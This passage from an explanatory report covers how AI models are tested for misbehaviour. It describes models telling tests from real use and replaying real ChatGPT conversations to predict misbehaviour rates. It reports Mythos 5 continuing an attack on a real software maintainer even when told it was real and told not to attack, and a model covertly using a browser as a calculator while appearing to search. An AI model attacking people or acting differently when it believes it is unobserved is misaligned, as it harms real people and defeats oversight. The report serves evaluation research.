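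Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in the July incident by treating a real software maintainer as part of the exercise. Anthropic found that Claude models in its own incidents similarly tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation, they added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more clarifications they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction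 not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

### Replaying real conversations

A tester can avoid many of the clues that reveal a test by building the test from records of real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had a candidate model write the next reply and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The work covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

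GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.4 per cent for real conversations. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A company choosing a new model would have it continue conversations begun by the old one, and the new model might recognise the replay from the old one's style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that how test-like a real conversation seems depends strongly on which model wrote it, enough to change how models rank at recognising tests. The effect persisted after they regenerated the last nine messages.

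Among kinds of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. A test built from prompts that had caused trouble before was correct in 7 of 13, little better than guessing.

The replays were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. The largest error was for using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

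Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The problem is greatest for agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI tested using another model to imitate the results of an agent's actions. When the imitating model had access to the original files and records of past results, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

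Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the product's own instructions may explain some of this variation. A company that compares one assistant's replays from March with another's from June could mistake a change in use or instructions for a difference between the assistants, so it should run all the candidates on the same recent conversations.

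Most outsiders have no access to such conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replays were right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between closely matched models. OpenAI also notes that people who agree to share their chats may not represent more sensitive uses.

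Replays reveal little about how attackers would approach the new model, because any attacks in the old conversations were adapted to the old one. They also usually miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers can replay more of the riskiest conversations and correct for the imbalance, but the old conversations may never give the new model an occasion to misuse abilities that the old one lacked.
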